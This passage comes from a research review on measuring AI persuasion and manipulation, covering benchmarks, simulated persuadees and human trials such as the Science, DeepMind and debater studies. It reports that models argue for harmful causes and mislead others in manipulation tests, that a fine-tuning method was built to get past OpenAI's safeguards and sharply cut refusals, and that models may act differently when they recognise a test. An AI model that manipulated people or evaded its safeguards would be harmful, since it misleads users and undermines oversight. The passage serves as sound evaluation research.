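Another approach is to measure whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Attempt to Persuade benchmark. Its 600 topics fall into six groups of 100, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories to serious crimes such as mass murder and human trafficking. The model under test is asked to argue for a statement in a three-round conversation with a simulated user, whose initial belief in the statement is 20 or lower on a scale of 100. Another model labels each message as an attempt to persuade or not, and a separate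 check identifies refusals.

GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried in about 30% of these cases. GPT-4o refused every time the researchers asked it for direct help with the same acts. Its safeguards were far better at preventing it from helping someone commit a crime than from persuading someone to commit one.

Counting attempts to persuade makes the simulated user less important, because the result no longer depends on whether the user is convinced. GPT-4o's rate of attempts on the most harmful topics stayed between 56% and 74% in tests with two models as the user and five as the labeller. The labels matched the majority view of three human readers on 84% of the messages checked. But the labelling model did no better than chance at grading the strength of an attempt on a 100-point scale, so the benchmark has only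 two categories.

The benchmark can measure how well a model's safeguards work, but not whether the model has reached a capability threshold, since a clumsy argument for joining a terrorist group counts as much as a brilliant one. Kowal and colleagues also retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own customisation service, using a method designed to get past the company's checks. Its refusal rate on the most harmful topics, which had ranged from 9% to 39% depending on the subject, fell to 2% or less. A low score that depends on refusals may therefore not last once someone with a little technical skill retrains the model.

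Willingness to manipulate also changes from one situation to another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six frontier models in 13,590 simulated scenarios, with settings such as selling a defective product, bargaining over tokens, debating a false claim and sitting on a hiring-style committee with a secret favourite. The study mostly measured how often or how far a model misled others, and ranked the models by how they behaved when permitted to manipulate. Across the first five settings, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, and the correlation was negative for four of the ten pairs of settings. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sales task.

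With only six models, each of those correlations is very unreliable, but an average near zero across ten pairs is hard to reconcile with a stable tendency to manipulate across settings. The researchers also found that the triggers for manipulation depended on how a model could gain from it. When a model could gain by misstating facts, as in the sales task, the difficulty of succeeding honestly mattered most. When it could gain by misrepresenting what it would do, instructions and penalties mattered more. A tester who varied only the instructions would therefore have found little change in the sales task. Zaman and colleagues did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, which could make all such results too reassuring.

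Even a harmless change to a model can alter its willingness to persuade. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the Attempt to Persuade benchmark with the instruction to persuade removed. The model still argued for 23% of the conspiracy theories. After further training on honest arguments for harmless positions, it argued for 59%. Its attempts on the most harmful topics rose only from 0 to 4%. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that a developer should test again after customising a model to sell or advise.

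### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

Most of these tests depend on a language model changing its mind as a person would. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) checked whether models and people shifted their beliefs in response to the same single arguments. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.079 and 0.178, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The strongest signs of a persuasive argument were the same for both, but people responded more to new information, assertive language and emotion, while models gave more weight to formatting and signs of credibility.

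Con artists depend heavily on emotion. If simulated victims underrate emotional appeals, a test on them could miss the kind of persuasion that fraud uses most, even if the same test is accurate for policy arguments.

Simulated people can be easier or harder to persuade than real people. In a study of environmental messages, *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), simulated participants raised their stated intentions to act more than real participants did. Dementaviciute and colleagues similarly found with Benign Request that GPT-4.1 mini accepted almost every request until they instructed it to resist. But in *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) found that an AI adviser with a hidden goal achieved it in 65.4% of its conversations with people and only 34.7% of those with simulated targets. The scenarios and models also differed between the two sets of conversations,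 so the targets may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer can't treat scores from simulated people as a worst case, because real people may be easier to persuade.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that the choice of simulated persuadee changed the ranking of the persuaders. This matters more than a constant error, which would still let a developer compare one model with the next. A language model alone was too easily swayed by an unskilled persuader, but a version with an explicit network of linked beliefs was not. In the Reduce Meat test, the persuadee had two personalities, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the rankings they produced had a correlation of −0.30. Replacing one persuadee model with another changed the rankings less. When Dementaviciute and colleagues reran small parts of two tests with a Claude model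 as the persuadee, the new rankings had correlations of 0.77 and 0.83 with the old. How the tester builds and instructs the simulated person may matter more than which company's model is used.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It asked participants to describe themselves, then had each one debate a persuader model. A simulated copy of each participant, built from the description, debated the same model. The persuader's scores were similar with the people and the copies. However, a judge model gave those scores after reading the conversations, so the result shows that the copies produce similar conversations, not that they change their minds when the people do.

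### What better testing can repair

Developers can deal with most refusals by testing a model before its safety training. According to Sherwood News, the simulated target in MakeMePay gave money to OpenAI's o1 model about 25% of the time before the company added its safety measures, and about 11% afterwards. The first figure is closer to what a developer needs for a threshold, and the difference shows how much the safeguards reduced the rate. OpenAI did not report separate early results for GPT-4.5 on MakeMeSay because the model did not refuse that game. Claude Fable 5.1 refused it every time, so a developer can't assume from one model's results that another doesn't need testing before safety training.

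Outside researchers can usually test only the released version of a model. They can exclude refusals and report them separately, as Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend, but they have nothing to score if the model refuses everything. Even without open refusals, the tests aren't interchangeable. Their average correlation in the nine-test study was still only 0.34, although indirect refusals may account for some of the remaining disagreement.

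Using several tasks prevents one unsuitable test from deciding the outcome. A developer worried about fraud would want games about money and trust, and would learn little from essays on public policy. The developer should not average the results, because an average would put Claude Fable 5.1 somewhere in the middle and hide both its skill at open argument and its refusal to manipulate. A separate alert threshold for each task avoids this, but a model that takes many tests is more likely to cross a threshold by chance, so the developer would have to repeat that test before acting on the result.

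More tasks do not help if they all use the same unrealistic persuadee. The remedy is to run some of the tests on people as well and check whether the models rank in the same order. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the judge with people in one test, Rationale, and its choice matched the human verdict in 77% of cases. That is good evidence that the judge recognises a persuasive argument, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini changes its mind as a person would. An earlier review led by Dementaviciute found that automated tests match people well when they score arguments but less consistently when they measure a change in belief or behaviour.

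Researchers can most easily check simulated people against real ones on harmless tasks, such as persuading them to eat less meat. They can't ethically try a convincing fraud on real people, so they would have to assume that a simulated person who responds realistically to arguments about meat also responds realistically to fraud. They would also need to repeat the check whenever they changed the model that plays the persuadee.

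## Short trials with human participants

A developer that doubts results from simulated people has to test the model on real ones. Researchers mostly do this with a randomised trial that each participant completes in a single sitting. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this design in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), which they believed was the largest study of AI persuasion at the time. It covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

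### The steps of a trial

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific. Each participant passed a short writing test, read a consent form and received one political issue at random. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them either to a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them of a fixed position, or to a control group in which nobody tried to persuade them. Afterwards, they rated the same statements again.

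If average agreement ends at 58 among people who talked to the model and 48 in the control group, the effect of the conversation is 10 percentage points. Researchers need the control group because people also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as thinking harder about the question the second time or clicking in a slightly different place. Random assignment spreads these people evenly between the groups, apart from chance, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the conversation.

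This is strong evidence for a narrow claim, namely that this conversation changed what these people said about this issue a few minutes later.

The size of the effect also depends on what the control group does. In some trials, the control group chats with an AI about a neutral topic, which removes any effect of simply talking to a chatbot. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a series of nine studies with 10,101 participants, Google DeepMind gave the control group static information cards. If the chatbot moves people by 10 points, the cards by 4 and a neutral chat by 0, the measured effect would be 6 points against the cards and 10 against the neutral chat. A developer therefore can't use a threshold from another company's trial unless it also uses the same kind of control group.

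### Guessing, payment and dropout

Control participants who have a neutral chat are under less pressure to please the researchers than participants whom the AI tries to persuade. Comparing the AI with a human persuader works better, because politeness should then raise both groups' scores. Measuring agreement by a choice that costs participants money, such as giving away part of their payment, also helps.

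Paid participants probably listen more patiently than most of the public would. In the Science trials they could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues think this suggests people found the conversations engaging, but doubt that many would have long political discussions with an AI outside a survey, which would limit a campaign's reach.

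Dropout can bias the comparison even when assignment was random. If the AI annoys the people it fails to persuade and they quit, it will look more persuasive than it was. Suppose 5% of the AI group leave, and their final ratings would have averaged 20 points below everyone else's. The group's measured average is then 1 point too high. That hardly matters for a 10-point effect, but it is half of a 2-point difference between two models. In the Science trials, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and the rate differed somewhat between groups. The main results held when the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

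Random assignment is harder to maintain when the persuader is a person, because someone has to be available to talk. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants assigned to a human partner were moved to the AI group if no partner turned up within three minutes. This accounted for 66 of the 141 people in the AI group. They may differ from the others, for instance because they took part when few other people did.

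### What made models more persuasive

The Science trials varied the model, its instructions and its training at random, so the researchers could estimate what each contributed.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message from the same model | 2.9 for GPT-4o, 3.6 for GPT-4.5 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
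| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Early trials, such as Anthropic's in 2024, had people read arguments. AI is more persuasive in conversation, which suggests that these trials underestimate what a chatbot can do.

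The most important result for a release rule is the gain in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o. As far as outsiders know, both versions were the same size, so the gain probably came from changes in how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training. The gain was more than twice what the researchers expected from ten times the computing power. A developer that tests only when it launches a bigger model could miss such a gain.

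The reply-picking method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which at least matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A release rule that held back a commercial model would not keep that level of persuasion from anyone able to repeat the work.

Models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, although the claims were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

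The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make information up, and its persuasiveness did not change significantly. This is close to the comparison between honest and deceptive persuasion that Google's definition of manipulation requires, but it is a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

Finally, the researchers estimated that a model with the best combination of all these features would have an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The average combination they tested had an effect of 9.4 points. A developer that tests its model with a plain instruction will therefore underestimate how persuasive a determined user could make it.

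### Voters in real elections

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, Nature, 2025) used a similar design during election campaigns. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, 2,306 US citizens stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. They then talked for three rounds with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random, and had instructions to be respectful and factual. Nature Asia pointed out that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

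*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect on voters at two to three points on a scale from 0 to 100. Smithsonian Magazine reported that Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved by almost four points, and Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump one moved by more than two. The shift was about ten points in Canada and Poland, and at least ten in a smaller trial on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The same kind of trial can therefore give very different results depending on the contest.

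Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The comparison is rough because the trial recorded positions on a scale rather than vote choice.

One referee made a similar objection in the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the paper. A committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has changed their view very little, so the referee asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. Another referee pointed out that the researchers had not directly measured behaviour, such as turnout or donations.

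### Opinions and actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to get participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive chats increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

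The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. These correlations are imprecise. With 15 combinations, the true figure could lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Random error in the estimates of the individual effects would also pull the correlation towards zero.

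Other results strengthen the evidence for a gap between opinion and action. Telling the AI to provide plenty of facts was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions but the least effective of the eight for getting signatures (16.2 points, against about 20 for the others). How much participants said they had learned closely predicted the effect on opinions but did not predict the effect on signing. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did.

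The researchers suggest that changing minds and getting sympathisers to act may need different techniques. If so, a threshold based only on opinion change could miss a model that is very good at mobilising people who already agree. A campaign can win an election by getting its own supporters to vote, without changing anyone's opinion. The choice of instructions for the test also matters, because a developer that used the best instructions for changing opinions would have recorded the weakest effect on signatures.

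Giving a signature still takes little effort, and the donations that the study also measured were small. The researchers do not claim that the results apply to more demanding decisions, such as getting vaccinated.

### Debate champions and professional canvassers

OpenAI's 2023 levels compared models with human persuaders, which requires a trial that includes both. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 people to persuade and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, a website randomly assigned each participant, in real time, to a frontier model or a human persuader for a text conversation about one of ten UK policies, without saying which it was. Some participants instead had a neutral chat with an AI. The table gives effects on opinion, in percentage points compared with that neutral chat.

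| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | Chose the policies and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
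| Professional canvassers | 19 | Received the policies 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Financial incentives did not make the human persuaders as effective as the AI. Every group except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. The advantage therefore seems to come from how much information the AI can supply in a short time. This makes it no less relevant to a threshold, because someone misusing a model has no reason to slow it down.

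The format did favour the AI in other ways. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but in a text chat they could not use their tone of voice or read faces, as fundraisers usually do. The researchers also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. All persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the results do not show whether a model would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

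In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the model to explain what individual donations achieve, because that approach had worked well in the petition study.

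These results are fairly robust to the usual weaknesses of short trials. Participants who wanted to please had the same reason to do so with a human persuader as with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that part of the effect on opinions remained months later, which would be surprising if people had only been polite. Between 3.5% and 5% of matched participants dropped out, and in the first two experiments fewer left the AI and control groups than the groups with human persuaders. The researchers calculated the most that this uneven dropout could have distorted the comparison, and the AI was still more persuasive.

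### A large trial without a control group

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used human trials to place models in risk zones. The lab recruited 8,913 people to talk with one of ten models about topics such as nuclear power and a ban on disposable plastics. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after the conversation, and the model tried to move them to the opposite side of the scale. Success rates ranged from 41% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 63% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The lab put most models in its yellow zone, which requires stronger safeguards and controlled deployment.

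The lab compared each person's ratings before and after the conversation but did not describe a control group, so readers can't tell how much of the 41% success rate would have happened anyway. Suppose a participant with no firm view clicks 4 the first time and 6 the second. If the model was trying to move her above 5, she counts as a success even if it had no influence on her. People who give an extreme first answer by accident also tend to move back towards the middle, which is the direction the model pushes them.

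The same problem affects the lab's "backfire effect", in which participants moved away from the model's position. This happened in 15% of cases for Claude 4 Sonnet and 28% for Qwen. Some of this movement may also be random, but a later edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), still describes it as reinforcing the person's original view.

The average shifts that the lab reported, from 1.83 to 2.36 points, are also hard to interpret. For Qwen, the average was 1.83 points, with 41% of participants moving towards the model's position and 28% moving away. If movements away counted as negative, the participants Qwen persuaded would have had to move by more than five points on average. The spread that the lab reported is too small for that, so the average must leave some participants out or ignore the direction in which they moved.

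Comparisons between the models are more trustworthy, provided the lab assigned models to participants at random. Chance movement would then affect every model's results about equally, and the 22-percentage-point gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen would be evidence that one persuades better than the other.

The lab also repeated the trial with OpenAI's o4-mini as the participant, which provides a rare check on simulated people. The simulated participants were easier to persuade, and Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate was 94% with them, compared with 63% with real people. The lab thought the overall pattern was similar enough that researchers might correct for the difference. However, across the nine models tested on both, the rank correlation between success rates with real and simulated participants is only about 0.5. GPT-4o ranked eighth with real people and second with simulated ones.

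### How many participants a trial needs

A trial can miss a real difference if it has too few participants. The number needed in each group depends on four things: the size of the difference, how widely people's answers vary, how willing the researchers are to mistake chance for a real difference, and how often they want to detect a real one. For the usual choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection (the trial's power), the formula is:

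participants per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. SD is the standard deviation, or how far individual answers typically lie from the average. If the SD is 25 points on a 100-point scale, the formula simplifies to 9,800 divided by the square of the difference.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Comparable result |
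|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 | A conversation with a typical model against no persuasion |
| 4.6 points | about 460 | AI against elite debaters |
| 3.5 points | 800 | Two versions of GPT-4o |
| 2 points | 2,450 | A small improvement between releases |
| 1 point | 9,800 | A very small improvement |

Detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people. It is therefore easy to show that a model persuades at all, but much harder to show that it persuades slightly better than the last one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* planned for 50 people per group. With a standard deviation of 25 points, groups of that size could reliably detect only differences of 14 points or more.

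Researchers often express the difference as a fraction of the standard deviation, known as Cohen's d. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) estimated that its experiment needed 1,050 participants, including 300 human persuaders, to detect a d of about 0.27 with 90% power. With a standard deviation of 25, that is roughly 7 points.

Measuring opinions before the conversation reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in people's final answers comes from their starting opinions and researchers can subtract that part. If the correlation between the first and last ratings is 0.8, the required number falls to 36% of the figure in the table, or 882 per group for a 2-point difference. The trials with debaters aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group, and their estimate of the AI's lead over the debaters had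 a margin of error of ±1.5 points.

Actions are the outcome closest to the harm, but measuring them precisely can take even more participants. When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether someone signs a petition, and about half of the people say yes, the standard deviation is 50 points instead of 25. Detecting a 2-point difference in the share who sign then takes 9,800 people per group.

A large company could afford such a trial. Paying 4,900 participants for half an hour each at £12 an hour, about what the trials with debaters paid, would cost around £29,000 before fees. It would be harder to repeat the trial for every candidate version of a model, on every topic that matters, in the weeks before a release.

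### Decisions that a short trial can support

Short trials work best for a threshold with a fixed human baseline. A developer could, for example, require safeguards if a model raises more money than professional canvassers do in a ten-minute text chat. The trials with canvassers show that researchers can run such a test and the difference can be large enough to detect with a few hundred people.

The developer would have to specify which people set the baseline. An ordinary Prolific worker had about half the effect of a coached debater, so "human level" could mean 5 points or 10. The developer would also have to specify the issues, the instructions, the time allowed and the outcome. Models may already have passed human level, since the frontier models in these trials, taken together, were more persuasive than every group of people they were compared with. A developer that considers this acceptable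 needs a higher threshold, such as a lead of a certain size over the canvassers, and a reason why that lead would be dangerous.

Short trials are much less useful for a rule that depends on small improvements from one release to the next. Adding participants reduces random error, but it does not correct for dropout or for participants who say what they think the researchers want to hear. Even with 2,450 people in each group, uneven dropout could produce a 1-point difference. A rule based on each version's total lead over a fixed baseline, such as Google's flashcards, is safer.

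Developers can feasibly detect larger differences between versions. A trial with about 800 people per group would probably have detected the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. On the same assumptions about pay, it would cost less than £10,000, so a developer could afford to run one after every substantial update, including those that don't change the model's name.

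## Differences between audiences and settings

Even a large trial that can measure how much more persuasive a model is than canvassers or flashcards does so for only one group of people and a few topics. Most trials so far have recruited British or American adults online and asked them about politics. A developer that releases a model worldwide also needs to know how it would affect a voter in India or a pensioner deciding where to put her savings.

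### Finance, health and policy in three countries

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* examines these differences with Gemini 3 Pro and gives a fuller account of the method behind the company's decision on that model. Its nine studies cover public policy, finance and health in the UK (3,590 participants), the US (3,749) and India (2,762).

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. Two groups talked for at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear and false urgency with one group, and not to deceive or make things up with the other. The third group read flashcards, which also favoured one side.

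Participants in the policy studies considered a national proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. Those in the finance studies divided an imaginary $1,000, or a sum in their own currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. Those in the health studies chose between two food supplements, one that worked better and one with fewer side effects.

Participants gave a position from 0 to 100 before and after receiving arguments from the chatbot or the cards. If the arguments supported the side a participant already favoured, the researchers counted a stronger belief when she moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. If the arguments opposed her side, the researchers counted a flip when she crossed the midpoint.

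Participants could then act on their view, once for free and once at a cost. They could sign a petition and give up part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, see a financial adviser and stake an extra $1 on their chosen investments, or see a health adviser and trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements.

The table combines results from the three countries. The percentages are calculated from the study's published counts, and the odds ratios compare each AI group with the flashcard group.

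| Outcome | Flashcards | AI with a goal only | AI with instructions to manipulate | Odds ratios (goal only; manipulate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: stronger belief | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39; 1.46 |
| Policy: flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83; 2.10 |
| Policy: petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25; 1.34 |
| Policy: donation | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25; 1.25 |
| Finance: stronger belief | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53; 4.76 |
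| Finance: flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05; 3.44 |
| Finance: adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16; 1.20 |
| Finance: investment | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38; 1.52 |
| Health: stronger belief | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73; 1.04 |
| Health: flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79; 1.42 |
| Health: adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05; 1.07 |
| Health: supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02; 1.16 |

By odds ratio, the AI had the largest effect in finance, a smaller one in policy and hardly any in health. In health, it did significantly better than the flashcards on only one measure, flipped beliefs, and only when it was instructed to manipulate. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another.

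The ranking of topics depends partly on how well the flashcards did. The manipulative AI strengthened the beliefs of 59% of participants in health and only 49% in finance, yet its odds ratio against the flashcards was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance, because the health cards did nearly as well as the AI and the finance cards did badly. The health cards quoted supposed members of a focus group, while the finance cards gave the views of analysts, and the researchers suggest that participants may have found the focus group more appealing. Because the cards differed so much in strength, the odds ratios can't show which topic leaves people most open to persuasion by AI.

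The 4.76 is also higher than 3.6, the highest odds ratio for belief change that Google reported when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro for release. The company may have used different measures or topics for the two figures. If so, an alert threshold set for one would not suit the other.

The nine studies show that one model's effect varies between topics. Because they tested only that model, they can't show whether a new model that is more persuasive than its predecessor in finance would also be more persuasive in health. A developer choosing a single test would want to know this. The disagreement among automated tests gives some reason to doubt that an improvement in one topic would also appear in the other.

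Results for belief also did not generalize to action within a single topic. In finance, the share of participants whose beliefs strengthened was 32 percentage points higher with the manipulative AI than with the cards, but the share who invested was 10 points higher. The AI's 3-point effect on seeing an adviser was not statistically significant.

### What the instructions to manipulate added

Google's critical level concerns manipulation, so the difference between the two AI groups is more relevant to it than the difference between either group and the flashcards. The two AI groups differed significantly in only three of the twelve comparisons (stronger beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health). The largest difference was in health, where the instructions to manipulate raised the share of flipped beliefs from 41% to 55%. The two groups did not differ significantly in action.

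In the policy studies, another language model detected manipulative techniques in 30.3% of replies from the AI instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other AI, yet the two changed policy opinions about equally. A developer would conclude that manipulation adds almost nothing if it tested only on policy, but that it matters a lot if it tested only on health.

Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

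### Differences between countries

Outcomes differed by country on all twelve measures. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and US samples did not differ significantly from each other on seven of the twelve measures in the study's table. In policy and health, participants in India were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign up, pay or donate. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their policy beliefs and to donate.

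The researchers take this as evidence that results from one region may not apply in another. However, their comparisons between countries pool all three groups, including people who only read the cards. If 30% of British card readers and 37% of British chatbot users signed a petition, and the figures in India were 50% and 57%, signing would differ by 20 points between the countries, but the AI would add 7 points in both. The published odds ratios combine the countries, so they don't show whether the AI's effect was larger in India.

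Participants in India also considered different topics, Indian policies and Indian funds, so differences in those studies may come from the subject as well as the audience. The health studies are better for comparing audiences because the supplements were apparently the same everywhere, and participants in India still differed from the others on every measure.

### Comparisons with human persuaders

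Studies by different research teams vary even more, because each team chooses its own model, format and subject. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, or half a point on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The difference was not statistically significant.

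That average fits few of the individual studies. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. People were more persuasive than the AI in some studies and less persuasive in others. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The single-message format and older models help explain why the result differs so much from those of the later trials in which frontier models beat debaters and canvassers in conversation.

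Hölbling and colleagues then tested whether the model, the format and the topic explained the variation. None had a significant effect on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of the differences between studies. In this combined analysis, conversations beat single messages by 0.49 standard deviations, and health topics beat political ones by 0.22.

The combined analysis estimates six numbers from only 12 results, which is too little data to support such exact figures. For example, it predicts that GPT-4 would beat human persuaders by 0.44 standard deviations in a conversation about health, but none of the seven studies tested one. It also estimates that the GPT-3 family is more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the statistical model may overfit, meaning that it may reflect chance features of these studies. The evidence that results vary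 is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why. The participants also came from online panels, mostly in the US, so the analysis can't predict results in other countries.

### Arguments fitted to personal data

A campaign or a fraudster may know a good deal about the person they are trying to persuade, so a trial in which the model knows nothing about the participants might underestimate its effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

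When GPT-4 had participants' personal data, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than with human opponents who had no such data. This means that when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 64% of the time (1.81 / 2.81). Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than those of human opponents, a difference that was not statistically significant. Personal data did not measurably help human opponents.

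One trial was too small to tell whether personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The original paper concluded that it did, based on a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the data (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) replaced that result in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49% increase in the odds, with a range from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase (P = 0.07), so the data may have helped a lot or not at all.

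Larger trials point to a small benefit from personalisation, which was 0.4 percentage points in the Science trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. Other results are mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's personalised messages were more influential than generic ones across four studies with 1,788 participants. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A fraudster who personalises messages using inaccurate data could therefore do worse than one who sends generic messages.

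The studies also personalise in different ways. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that some use people's initial opinions and others use their demographic details, and suggests that this may explain the conflicting findings. A developer can deal with much of the uncertainty by adding a group for which the model receives the kind of data a real attacker would have.

People's existing opinions may also matter. In the debates by Salvi and colleagues, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data fell from 81% overall to 64% on the topics people felt most strongly about, and was no longer significant. The 64% estimate comes from a third of the debates and ranges from −15% to +216%, so it doesn't show that strong opinions protect people. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites another study in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments depended on people's prior stance, their knowledge of the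 topic and how much it mattered to them.

### Election campaigns outside the laboratory

A result may change more between a study and real life than between one topic and another. Political scientists have tested human campaigns in real life by randomly choosing which voters a campaign contacts. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments and added nine of their own. Their best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election.

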